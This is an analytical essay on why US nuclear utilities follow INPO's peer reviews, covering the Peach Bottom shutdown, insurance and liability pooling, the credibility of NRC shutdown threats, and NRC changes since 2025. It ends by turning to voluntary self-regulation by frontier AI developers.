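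The commissioners voted 3–0 on April 17, 1989, to let Peach Bottom restart, just over two years after the order. Zech warned the company that the NRC would be watching closely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, 24 of the 39 control room operators had worked there before the shutdown. The company had retrained them all and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

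### What it cost, and who paid

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, electricity bought from elsewhere and its share of the fine. That is 200 times the $1.25 million fine and about 500 times the six earlier fines combined.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the cost of the order. Unit 2 was already refueling when the order came, and Unit 3 needed new pipes, so the reactors would have been idle for some of the period anyway. But the $250 million covers only one company's costs. Three co-owners also lost power from the plant and sued Philadelphia Electric, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

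A shutdown puts less pressure on executives if they can pass its cost on to customers. In Pennsylvania a utility could not charge customers for the extra cost of replacement power if unreasonable or imprudent management had caused the outage. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which set electricity rates, removed about $5.85 million from the company's rates for replacement power in April 1987 alone. In July the company announced that it would not seek to recover replacement power costs "whose sole and proximate cause was the NRC Order". That wording left room for dispute about periods when a reactor might have been idle anyway. In August the commission opened an investigation and gave the company the burden of proving that customers should pay for any of the replacement power.

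Shareholders seem to have paid most of the cost of the shutdown. In its annual report, the company put its shutdown costs for 1987 at $58 million. Newspaper stories collected by Three Mile Island Alert put the cost of replacement power for the whole shutdown at $168 million and a state penalty at $46 million. In August 1989 the company agreed not to charge customers for $24.3 million of its shutdown costs. It was seeking another $107 million through a rate increase at the time, so customers may have paid for part of the recovery.

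The license was therefore only part of the financial threat. The NRC stopped the reactors, and the state commission kept the company from passing on much of the cost. Everett and his shareholders would have had less to fear from the same NRC order if the state commission had been more lenient.

### How well the case supports the view

INPO had identified the central problem, managers who tolerated poor work, more than two years before the NRC's order. It had graded the plant, written to the chief executive, met him in private and sent people back to check. Despite this, operators still slept on duty. Within days of the order, Everett was asking INPO for help and worrying about his job. These facts make it hard to believe that peer review would have been enough at Peach Bottom without a public sanction behind it.

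But the NRC could have suspended the license at any time in those years, and Everett presumably knew that. If fear of the NRC gives INPO's warnings their force, it is hard to explain why he argued with Pate in January 1986. Perhaps he didn't believe the NRC would ever go that far. He had some reason to doubt it, since the NRC's fines had averaged about $81,000 and it had not penalized the company when an NRC inspector found an operator apparently asleep. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that a license strengthens peer review when the owner expects the regulator to use its power.

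NRC staff wrote in 1988 that the Peach Bottom shutdown and its cost should have sent "a clear message" to all license holders, and they justified the additional fine as a way to increase the deterrent. An unnamed industry source had expressed a similar idea in September 1987, telling the trade newsletter *Inside N.R.C.* that the industry might need to find a "sacrificial utility" if it wanted credibility. After Peach Bottom, a chief executive with a low INPO grade had at least one vivid example of where it could lead.

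But the order did not bring about all the changes by itself. For months afterward, the company offered a plan that left its headquarters largely unchanged. INPO pressed for changes that the NRC had not obtained, above all for new managers at headquarters and for senior executives to answer for their failures. Pate also objected to the inspectors, committees and outside advisers that the company was adding to watch the plant and please the NRC. He thought that together they would undermine the line managers who had to run the plant, and wrote that the company was using the NRC's supposed wishes "as a crutch". An owner who wants a suspension lifted has an incentive to add whatever looks reassuring to the regulator, and INPO was well placed to tell the company when this would do more harm than good.

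It is less clear that the NRC would have accepted less from the company without INPO. Pate feared in August 1987 that the company's first plan might win approval, but the NRC's regional administrator had already raised many questions about it, and the commissioners rejected the plan's main premise in September. The two organizations also shared information. At Pate's request, the company gave the NRC his letter, and in March 1988 the NRC asked the company for anything it gave INPO about the restart and for the results of INPO's next evaluations. From then on, the company could expect a bad INPO report to count against it with the NRC.

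This helps to explain why Pate's criticism apparently achieved more in 1988 than in 1986, although its substance had changed little. By 1988 the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. But by then Pate was also writing to the board, not just the chief executive, and asking the company to show his criticism to the plant's co-owners and the insurer. Joseph Rees calls this kind of pressure communal in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and it did not depend directly on the license. Three Mile Island Alert attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. The NRC records that he and Austin left two months after Pate's letter, but does not explain why. The board faced the shutdown, the letter and angry co-owners all at once, so nobody can say with confidence which mattered most.

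Peach Bottom shows that private warnings and modest fines can fail together for years, but not how often private warnings succeed on their own. INPO's letters to the company became public because things went so badly wrong, and a utility that quietly fixed its plant after a poor grade would have left no such record. The three other plants in INPO's lowest category in early 1986 would be a better test, but Pate did not name them in his letter to Everett. If they recovered promptly without an order, the license would look less important, although their executives might still have acted because they feared an order.

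## The view that peers and insurers did the work

Many people who have run or studied INPO explain its influence without mentioning the NRC's power over licenses. They argue that an accident at one plant would hurt the owners of all the others, so the owners have good reason to police one another, which they do through peer pressure among executives and through insurance.

### Hostages of each other

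Joseph Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews for his study of INPO. He called the arrangement he found "communitarian regulation" and thought other industries could learn from it. In his view, the Three Mile Island accident united the utilities against the unsafe ones among them.

If 20 companies own reactors and 19 run them well, the 19 still can't fully protect themselves by spending more on their own plants, because the public and its politicians may judge all reactors by the worst one. At some point they gain more by helping or shaming the twentieth than by improving their own plants further. The danger can cross borders. Camacho notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of reactor construction in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power.

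Companies with a shared interest may not all work toward it, since each might like inspectors to be strict with everyone else. Rees's answer to this problem includes communal pressure and what he calls "industrial morality." The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how industrial morality works in a plant. INPO spells out what each job involves and how a responsible person in it behaves. By that standard, a supervisor who tolerates sloppy testing has failed at the job, whether or not an NRC inspector would find a violation.

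Rees considered the government's role, and his book has a chapter on the NRC as well as one on INPO. But he put much more weight on the industry's own norms than the license explanation does.

### An audience of chief executives

INPO's annual reading of the grades turns this general interest into pressure on particular people. A chief executive could tell shareholders that a plant's problems were minor and few of them would know better, but the other chief executives would. Some of them have lent INPO the inspectors who wrote the findings, and all of them could suffer if the plant had an accident. According to the oil spill commission's researchers, one chief executive said the process gets the industry's leaders "focused on the poor performer". They can offer to lend the company experienced staff and can help push out bad managers.

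Executives who had faced peer criticism through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told Claims Journal in 2010 that it was serious. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal units in Ohio. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. The article attributed INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and private criticism from peers, not to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment.

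INPO's former head, James Ellis, likewise credited chief executives' involvement and the pressure of grades, peers and insurance rates. His other three reasons were that INPO works only on nuclear safety, that the industry supports it with standards, advisers and loaned staff, and that it stays independent of its board, members and the regulator.

He also thought the industry had unusual advantages. Most utilities served their own regions and competed little, and they used nearly identical technology with few trade secrets, so they lost little by helping one another. He called self-regulation "not sufficient" and listed INPO's role as a complement to the regulator among the reasons it worked.

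This testimony deserves some weight because these people saw INPO's pressure firsthand. But executives may prefer to credit their own commitment rather than fear of a regulator. They had also never run reactors without a license requirement. A constant threat that applies equally to every plant is easy to overlook when explaining why one plant improved and another didn't.

### The insurer's terms

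Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the plant owners control, covers damage to the plants, cleanup on site and some losses from interrupted power production. It provides essentially all the property insurance that American nuclear utilities buy, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019). An owner that lost its NEIL coverage would therefore struggle to replace it.

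The owners also share each other's losses. If claims drain its funds, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. For the two-reactor South Texas Project, NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) set a premium of $4.785 million and a possible extra charge of up to $47.85 million.

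NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with top INPO ratings, but the discount was probably a weak incentive. Even if a poor rating had doubled South Texas's premium on this policy, the extra $4.8 million would have been less than half the cost of recovering from one simple emergency shutdown, as estimated by INPO's Jeff Place. Owners also buy other coverage from NEIL, so the full effect could be larger, but it would still be small compared with the cost of a long outage.

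Losing the coverage would be far worse. NEIL requires license holders to be active members of INPO or, if they leave, to tell NEIL promptly and show how they will get equivalent oversight. No owner had tried the second option when the oil spill commission reported in 2011. The commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss canceling the insurance of any member that left INPO.

### Paying for another company's accident

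The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who compensates the public after a nuclear accident. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of liability insurance. If claims exceed that, every owner of a large power reactor must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. The NRC set those limits in 2023, when it last adjusted them for inflation. With 94 reactors, the contributions could reach nearly $15 billion, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent.

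A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion, spread over roughly seven years, for an accident at another company's plant. The owner of the damaged plant would pay the same amount per reactor as every other owner. The Act thus gives owners more reason to monitor each other's plants than to be careful at their own, although an owner whose carelessness caused an accident would also lose a reactor. No accident has exhausted the first layer of coverage, which is now $500 million and used to be smaller, so no owner has ever been charged.

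Jack Devanney, an engineer and fierce critic of the NRC, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". In his account, Three Mile Island made the utilities realize they were effectively each other's insurers, so they founded INPO.

The timing doesn't fit very well. In 1979 an owner's maximum contribution under Price-Anderson was only $5 million per reactor, which was trivial compared with the cost of a plant. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, when INPO was almost nine years old. Price-Anderson may help explain why utilities kept supporting INPO, but in 1979 they had much more to fear from the public reaction to another accident than from this payment.

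### An inspector without a government regulator

Devanney goes further than Rees or Ellis. He thinks that if the NRC vanished tomorrow, the running of the plants "would not deteriorate at all", because INPO would prevent it. He argues that INPO's inspectors are experienced operators who know where to look and have a stake in the result. He thinks NRC inspectors care mostly about paperwork. A manager at a university reactor told him about planting an obvious but harmless error in the records before each NRC visit so that the inspector would have something to find. The manager worried more about the insurer's inspectors. A commenter on Devanney's essay, who had apparently worked at a plant, recalled going to great lengths to please INPO but fighting the NRC when that was justified.

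These are only anecdotes, and the university reactor did not belong to INPO. They also concern the quality of inspectors rather than why an owner acts on bad news. An owner who respects INPO's inspectors more than the NRC's may still fear the NRC's orders more.

Devanney would change INPO too. He complains that the big utilities control it and have little desire for new competitors, that it is a monopoly bloated by paperwork, and that it pursues safety without regard to cost. He would repeal Price-Anderson and have inspectors report directly to insurers. Plants could choose among competing inspection firms, with their insurer's approval. Congress would replace lawsuits over radiation with automatic payments based on each person's exposure, and only government bodies could sue or prosecute a plant for negligence.

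Devanney's main model is shipping, where private classification societies inspect vessels and insurers rely on their certificates. But governments also inspect ships in their ports and can detain unsafe ones. An insurer's refusal to cover a reactor would stop it only if the law, or perhaps the owner's lenders, required insurance. If the law required it, the insurer's approval would work much like a license. Devanney makes a reasonable case that private inspectors could do most of the inspecting, but a weaker case that no public power to stop a plant would be needed.

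### Learning as a motive

Utilities may also listen to INPO because its advice is good. Devanney describes a case from before INPO existed, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure as Three Mile Island eighteen months earlier. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening in time to prevent damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry. INPO's event reports now share such lessons.

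Khan (1998) tried to model this learning in an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. She used system dynamics, which simulates how quantities affect one another over time. For instance, fewer breakdowns might leave mechanics more time for preventive maintenance, which further reduces breakdowns. Khan first modeled how information flows through the industry and how INPO runs its own organization. She then linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to see how learning from INPO changes a plant's performance.

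In the simulation, as Camacho summarizes it, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even when its purpose was safety rather than efficiency. A simulation like this can show that learning is a plausible cause of better performance, but not how much of the real improvement came from INPO, because the simulated effect depends on what the modeler assumes about how well plants learn.

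The possible gains were large. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time, and by the late 2000s they ran over 90 percent of the time. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that difference is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $105 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. INPO was not responsible for all of the increase. Even Devanney, who admires INPO's early work, attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to growing demand for power from plants that had been underused.

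The profit from running a plant well may be enough to make most utilities follow INPO's advice without any threat, but it was not enough for Philadelphia Electric, which ignored good advice about Peach Bottom for years.

### What these pressures owe to the license

Defenders of the license explanation can reply that the insurance pressures depend on the license. The Atomic Energy Act makes Price-Anderson coverage a condition of a power reactor's license, so an owner can't keep its reactor running if it refuses to help pay for accidents at other plants. NRC rules require owners to carry $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, or as much as they can get privately if that is less. A utility that left INPO might lose its NEIL coverage, and without a replacement it would violate its license and could lose it.

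Some of the pressure from peers also comes from fear of a shutdown. Executives who worry that one accident could ruin them all are partly worrying about how governments would respond. Germany's owners lost their reactors to a political decision after the accident at Fukushima, in Japan. The insurer NEIL has a stake in the NRC's decisions too, because a damaged plant may need the agency's approval to restart, and a longer outage can mean a bigger claim.

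Coal ash offers a rough comparison. Electric utilities opposed federal rules on this toxic waste from their coal plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency left them to follow a voluntary industry plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO, but the accident happened in the part of its business that lacked a strong federal regulator. The coal ash plan also lacked INPO's inspections, grades and shared liability, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

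The reply shows that the license requirement makes insurance compulsory, but not that executives obey INPO because they fear a license suspension. Congress could in principle impose shared liability on an industry that needs no license, and the shame of getting a bad grade in front of peers doesn't depend on insurance law.

The leaders of the NRC and INPO each say they value the other organization. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that today's levels of safety and reliability "are possible because of what INPO does". Nieh went to INPO in June 2024 as an executive on loan from the utility Southern Nuclear. At an NRC conference in March 2026, he argued for lighter NRC oversight and recalled finding that Southern Nuclear had planned nearly $1 million of work to answer questions from NRC inspectors who had not identified any violation.

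Michael King, the NRC's senior staff official, added that INPO had sometimes noticed declining performance before the NRC did, at plants that met every federal requirement. But INPO's head, Robert Willard, told the same audience that his organization believed in a strong, independent regulator because "it benefits us" (transcript in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). Willard had little reason to volunteer this if he thought INPO could manage just as well alone, though people tend to be polite about their partners at conferences.

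### The newcomers of 2026

New reactor companies allow a partial test, because most have no operating license to lose. If fear of losing a license drives utilities to join INPO, these companies should be slower to join. Of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot program, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's supplier program by April 2026. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and the other four gave no answer.

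Newcomers outside the pilot were more willing to work with INPO. Its supplier program had 11 reactor vendors, including young companies such as X-energy and NuScale, and it had signed nondisclosure agreements with another seven. Place said the few companies INPO had not yet talked to included some in the pilot.

On July 21 TerraPower went further and became a full operating member of INPO. It was the first advanced reactor company to do so, according to its *CEO Statement* (2026). TerraPower had a construction permit for its Wyoming plant but no operating license. It plans to apply for one by March 2028, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), and expects to finish the plant in 2030.

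TerraPower joined INPO years before it would have a license to lose, but the hope of getting a license can push a company toward INPO much as the fear of losing one might. Place told Gallier that any newcomer using the NRC's traditional licensing rules, as TerraPower intends to, must meet the federal training requirement, which existing plants satisfy through INPO's accreditation. TerraPower will also need insurance.

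The pilot companies can run their first reactors under Department of Energy authorization, so they face less of this pressure for now. Natura fits the pattern, since it already had NRC approval to build a small reactor at a Texas university. Kairos Power fits it less well because it was not among the 11 vendors in INPO's program, even though it had NRC approval for a demonstration reactor in Tennessee, according to Energy Connects' *Bill Gates-Backed TerraPower Wins US Approval for Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2026).

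Other differences could explain the gap. TerraPower is building a large plant for the commercial grid, while several pilot companies are working on very small reactors that differ greatly from the ones INPO knows. INPO is partly responsible, because in January it had not decided what support to offer reactors under the Department's authorization. The companies also guard their designs, which makes them less like the cooperative regional utilities Ellis described.

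The established owners have a reason to recruit the newcomers, because an accident at a startup's reactor could damage the whole industry. Place has made this argument to them repeatedly, but by April it had not persuaded most of the pilot companies to join. This suggests that peer pressure has little effect on firms outside the group. They have no grade to defend in front of other executives, and many have little operating income to lose.

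A better test may come soon. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs sustained a chain reaction between June and early November. If companies running reactors under the Department's authorization join INPO before they need anything from the NRC, Rees's explanation will look stronger. If they wait until they apply for commercial licenses, it will be harder to believe that peers alone could have made self-regulation work.

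## The view that the threat was too drastic to be believed

The NRC's power to stop a reactor can frighten an owner only if the owner thinks the NRC will use it. Skeptics think owners had good reason to doubt that, because closing a large plant does so much damage. If the skeptics are right, the license can't explain much of INPO's influence.

### How often the NRC has ordered a shutdown

Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* calls the Peach Bottom order "the first and only occasion" on which the NRC ordered a nuclear plant to shut down. That is wrong. The known orders cover eight reactors:

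| Date | Reactors | Grounds | Already idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1979 | Beaver Valley 1, Surry 1 and 2, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee | Error in earthquake calculations | Beaver Valley 1, Surry 2 |
| 1981 | Diablo Canyon 1 | Earthquake design | Had only a low-power license |
| March 1987 | Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | Operators asleep or inattentive | Peach Bottom 2 |

The 1979 orders came two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. The engineering firm Stone and Webster had used a computer program that let earthquake loads on a pipe cancel each other out. If horizontal shaking pushed a pipe support with a force of 10 and vertical shaking pushed it the other way with a force of 8, the program would calculate a load of 2. In a real earthquake both forces might push the same way, so engineers should have added them to get 18, or used a standard formula that gives about 13. The NRC concluded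 that an earthquake might disable safety systems and their backups together. It told Surry's owner to put Unit 1 into cold shutdown within 48 hours and to leave Unit 2, which was down for repairs, as it was. Beaver Valley's owner had already stopped its reactor on March 9.

These orders show that the NRC was willing to stop several reactors at once. But they gave careless managers at other plants little reason to worry, because the problem was an engineering error that the owners could fix without admitting to bad management. Maine Yankee's order lasted about ten weeks, until the owner had redone the calculations and modified the pipes. In a letter that June, the NRC wrote that it was mindful of the economic hardship and was trying to avoid unnecessary delays.

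The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted five operating plants that the government had ordered shut in 25 years (*Nuclear Regulation*, 1987). That fits the table if GAO counted the four sites from 1979 plus Peach Bottom and left out Diablo Canyon, which was not yet in full operation. The NRC does not seem to have ordered an operating power reactor to shut down since 1987, or ever to have revoked a power reactor's operating license for misconduct. A narrower version of the campaign group's claim may therefore be true, that Peach Bottom is the only plant the NRC has ordered shut because of how people behaved there.

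The NRC attributes the low number to owners generally shutting down voluntarily once they understand how serious a problem is. An NRC official told GAO that the agency usually talks to the utility first. If that fails, it can issue a "show cause" order, which requires the owner to explain why the plant should not shut down. Some owners have closed their plants at that point.

An owner that shuts down a reactor voluntarily may still need the NRC's approval to restart it. Rancho Seco, a plant near Sacramento, went offline after an accident in December 1985, and the NRC had still not let it restart by May 1987. The number of formal orders therefore understates how often the license has kept a reactor idle.

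### How likely must a shutdown be?

A simple rule helps to show what the skeptics are claiming. An owner that cares only about money will comply with a safety demand when

*chance of the sanction × cost of the sanction > cost of complying*

Suppose a repair costs $10 million, and skipping it could lead to a shutdown as expensive as Peach Bottom's, which cost about $250 million. The repair is worth making if the chance of a shutdown is above 4 percent, because 4 percent of $250 million is $10 million. At 3 percent, the expected loss is only $7.5 million, so the owner would save money on average by skipping the repair.

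Even if a fine of $1.25 million were certain, it would not justify the repair, which costs eight times as much. Yet that was the largest fine in the NRC's history when the agency proposed it for Peach Bottom. The previous record was $900,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

Skeptics think the chance of a shutdown was usually far below 4 percent. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979. If Peach Bottom's two reactors are the only ones the NRC stopped for misconduct, the rate is at most one per 2,000 reactor-years, or 0.05 percent a year. Over ten years, an average owner would face about a 0.5 percent chance of a shutdown, which would justify spending only $1.25 million.

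But the risk of a shutdown order was surely well above average for the owner of a badly run plant. As of January 1986, INPO had recently put Peach Bottom and three other plants in its lowest category, and within 15 months the NRC had ordered one of the four to shut down. A one-in-four chance would justify repairs of more than $60 million, though four plants are too few to support a real estimate.

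Owners also had to fear long outages that began without an order. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated that since Three Mile Island about 48 American reactors had shut down for more than a year to restore safety, at a total cost of roughly $82 billion, or about $1.7 billion each (Gavett (2012), in *David Lochbaum*). With about 100 reactors running for 32 years, that is around 1.5 percent per reactor per year, or more than 4 percent over three years. The NRC was not behind every one of these outages, so the threat from the license was somewhere between this rate and the lower rate of formal orders.

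The rule also wrongly treats the company as one person. The executive who has to pay for a repair out of this year's budget may have retired by the time a shutdown happens. But an executive who could lose their job over a shutdown may fear it more than you would expect from the company's financial losses alone.

### Critics who found the NRC too lenient

GAO thought owners had little way of knowing when the NRC would shut a plant, because the NRC had no guidelines for deciding. At a congressional hearing in May 1986, its five commissioners could not agree on what counted as an undue risk. One of them, James Asselstine, thought the agency should have closed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before a serious equipment failure in 1985. Lando Zech, who later chaired the NRC during the Peach Bottom shutdown, knew of no event at any plant in 1985 that amounted to undue risk.

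GAO examined Davis-Besse and four other plants with long records of trouble, none of which the NRC had ordered to close. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the NRC found more than 600 violations between 1981 and 1984 and fined the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), over $400,000. During one review period of just over a year, the NRC met TVA's managers 13 times to tell them what was wrong. At Brunswick in North Carolina, the owner had not done some required safety tests since the plant's two reactors began running six and eight years earlier, and neither the owner nor the NRC had noticed. Pilgrim in Massachusetts had management problems that INPO called "long-standing" in its reports, but the plant kept running until its owner shut it down in April 1986.

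Both of the main explanations of INPO's influence have trouble accounting for the Pilgrim plant. INPO had criticized the plant's managers, the NRC had fined its owner, and the owner could have lost permission to run it, yet the problems persisted. Either the owner didn't expect the NRC to withdraw that permission, or the managers couldn't fix the plant.

GAO advised the NRC to tell utilities what kinds of problems could lead to a shutdown. The NRC's research director replied that there could be no "cookbook", because each plant had its own design, staff and license conditions. That is reasonable, but an owner who can't tell which problems would lead to a shutdown may assume that its own plant is nowhere near one.

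*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, published in 1996 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), went further. POGO wrote that the NRC could withdraw a license but "passively allows" plants to neglect safety. It counted at least 62 plants that had not made safety improvements the NRC considered a high priority. The title comes from the testimony of an NRC official who thought the agency had given in to industry pressure.

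One of POGO's examples concerns Watts Bar, a TVA plant in Tennessee that was then unfinished. In 1991 the NRC's senior staff official wrote that the plant's problems would normally lead to a large fine, but that he doubted a fine would achieve more than TVA's many failed improvement programs had. POGO saw this as charity, but he may also have been realistic about fines. If so, the NRC needed to threaten something worse.

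POGO also described the South Texas plant, where a backup cooling pump was out of order for 40 days although the rules allowed only three. The NRC later admitted that it had routinely given the owner "additional latitude" to fix known problems. It fined the owner $325,000 for this and other failures. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) similarly concluded that the NRC had relied on owners' promises at several plants, including Millstone in Connecticut, while conditions got worse.

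The critics also complained that the NRC was inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* points out that the agency was much more lenient in 2007, when people at Peach Bottom were again caught sleeping. These were security guards, not reactor operators, so a milder response made some sense.

Utilities had the opposite complaint. A 1994 study by the consulting firm Towers Perrin, which the industry paid for, called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive", according to Walker and Wellock. The study also found that most utilities were reluctant to speak openly because they feared retribution from the NRC. POGO thought this fear was extraordinary, since the NRC punished so little. The fear is evidence against the skeptics, though owners may have exaggerated it to win lighter rules. If it was real, the NRC could frighten owners without closing many plants.

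### Did INPO fail first?

Lochbaum (2008) used the long outages to criticize INPO as well. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a declining plant should fall below INPO's first. If INPO could make owners respond, their plants would recover before they broke federal rules. Lochbaum listed eight plants where this had not happened, including D.C. Cook in Michigan, Salem in New Jersey and Palo Verde in Arizona, and concluded that INPO had "failed repeatedly".

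The decline of these plants is good evidence that INPO's pressure is not always enough. But the plants also had NRC licenses to lose, so their decline is equally good evidence that fear of the NRC is not always enough. The list also leaves out any plants that recovered quietly after a bad grade.

INPO must also notice a problem before any threat, however believable, can make an owner fix it. At TVA's Sequoyah plant, radiation monitors were unreliable for nearly 15 years, and POGO reports that both INPO and the NRC missed this in their audits.

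Lochbaum did not think most owners needed to be threatened. He told Gavett that most do more than the NRC requires because they don't want a billion-dollar asset to become a billion-dollar liability. He wanted the NRC to concentrate on the few that lag behind. If he is right, the license may matter mainly at those few plants.

### A severe sanction kept in reserve

A threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out. We therefore can't tell from the number of shutdown orders whether owners ignored the threat or complied so promptly that the NRC had no need to act.

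Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, explain in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) how a rarely used sanction can still be effective. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company won't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, fines and criminal penalties to suspension of the license, and finally to revocation. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate. Most cases end near the base because the company knows the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

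A small penalty can then have some of the effect of a large one. Suppose an owner is fined $1.25 million and expects that ignoring the underlying problem will raise the chance of a $250 million shutdown from 1 to 5 percent. That increase adds $10 million to the owner's expected costs. With the fine, the total is $11.25 million, enough to justify the $10 million repair. A bad INPO grade costs far less than a fine, but it could have a similar effect if the owner thought that ignoring it would eventually bring in the NRC.

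Ayres and Braithwaite accept the skeptics' point that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely be able to use it, because closing a company over a modest offense is unfair and politically difficult. A regulator therefore needs milder measures as well. The NRC has many, from noncited violations to orders.

But the theory also requires the regulator to move up the pyramid when a company resists. Before 1987, Peach Bottom's owner had learned to expect mainly further fines, and TVA to expect further meetings, so both had reason to think the regulator would not go to the top of the pyramid.

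Fort Calhoun in Nebraska is a better example of the theory at work. NRC inspectors found that the plant lacked protection against a severe flood. Its owner argued that such a flood was unlikely, but the NRC insisted on new barriers and watertight doors. In 2011 the Missouri River rose higher than the plant had been prepared for a year earlier, and Lochbaum credits the NRC with keeping the plant's safety equipment usable. The NRC did this without revoking a license. Its power to revoke one may have helped it insist, though nobody can show that the owner would have refused a weaker agency.

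Lochbaum also described how the NRC began to enforce its rules more strictly after a critical cover story in *Time* magazine in 1996. Nine reactors stayed shut for all of 1997. In his account, the industry complained to Congress, which threatened in 1998 to cut the agency's budget by 40 percent, and the NRC backed off. This is one critic's version, but it suggests that the threat of a shutdown can be believable against one owner and much less believable against many at once.

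The NRC has since made its intentions clearer. In 2000 it introduced a published scale on which worse inspection findings bring closer supervision, and at the last step the plant is not allowed to operate. GAO had asked for something close to this in 1987. The owner of a declining plant can now see how many steps remain, although the NRC still decides how serious each finding is.

### The NRC since 2025

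The threat is believable only if the NRC can find problems and is free to act on them. Both conditions have become less certain since President Trump ordered an overhaul of the agency in May 2025.

*Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, recommended cutting the NRC's 49 routine inspection procedures by 70 percent. About 11 procedures produced 80 percent of the violations, so the group thought many of the others were a poor use of time. It also wanted to eliminate several team inspections and leave more of the work to the inspectors stationed at each plant.

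The NRC has granted only part of what the lobbying group wanted. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, set out changes due to start on July 1, 2026. The NRC kept the team inspection that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which the group had wanted to abolish. But the team will have two fewer members and a narrower task, and will visit only every three years. Engineering teams will also visit every three years.

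Inspections that rarely find violations may be a waste of time, or they may be the reason violations are rare. In the earlier example, an owner faced a 4 percent chance of a $250 million shutdown. If fewer inspections halve that chance, the owner can justify spending only $5 million on prevention instead of $10 million, even though the NRC's legal powers are the same. After Peach Bottom, the NRC had moved in the other direction by allowing inspections without advance notice to the utility, GAO reported in 1989.

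The agency's independence is also in question. Former NRC commissioners and senior staff discussed it at a private meeting at Columbia University in February 2026. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes the discussion without naming the speakers. In 2025 the president fired one commissioner, Chris Hanson, and the agency lost its senior staff official and its general counsel. Many other employees also left. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules and may ask for changes before they become final.

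Several participants feared that commissioners would hesitate to resist the White House and that staff would doubt their superiors' support. An administration that wants more nuclear power might not welcome an order to close a large plant. Even if the NRC's staff have not become more timid, an owner who thinks they have will take their warnings less seriously. One participant saw no immediate danger to safety but expected today's decisions to cause problems later.

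Supporters of lighter inspection think the industry's own programs can handle more of the oversight. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers some of the NRC's checks on safety culture redundant, because plants already monitor it through their own programs and INPO's. The idea has some merit. INPO's inspectors look more closely at how people work than the NRC's do, and even Lochbaum agreed in 2008 that plants were performing better than in the past.

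INPO could probably take over some of the NRC's inspections, but it can't order a plant to shut down. If it discovered another Peach Bottom, it would still depend on the owner, the other utilities or the NRC to act. It could share more of its findings with the NRC, but plant staff might then tell INPO's inspectors less. INPO also has less influence among new reactor companies. One participant at the Columbia meeting said that some reactor startups disdained INPO and were turning for advice to Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research center with less experience running commercial plants.

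Another participant wanted INPO and the Nuclear Energy Institute to speak up for a strong, independent regulator, as INPO's head did the following month. If the change weakens INPO's influence over the utilities, the public may not find out for some time, because the first signs would probably appear in INPO's grades, which are secret, and the NRC's inspection teams will visit less often.

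## The view that AI companies can regulate themselves without a license

Supporters of self-regulation for frontier AI think developers can police one another much as nuclear utilities do through INPO, but without a license to back this up. This became American policy in the fall of 2026. On September 29, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

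### What a developer can lose today

A company needs no federal license to train a frontier model in the United States or to release one to Americans. If the model causes harm, the company may face lawsuits, lose customers or pay a fine under state law. But it has no operating license for an agency to revoke.

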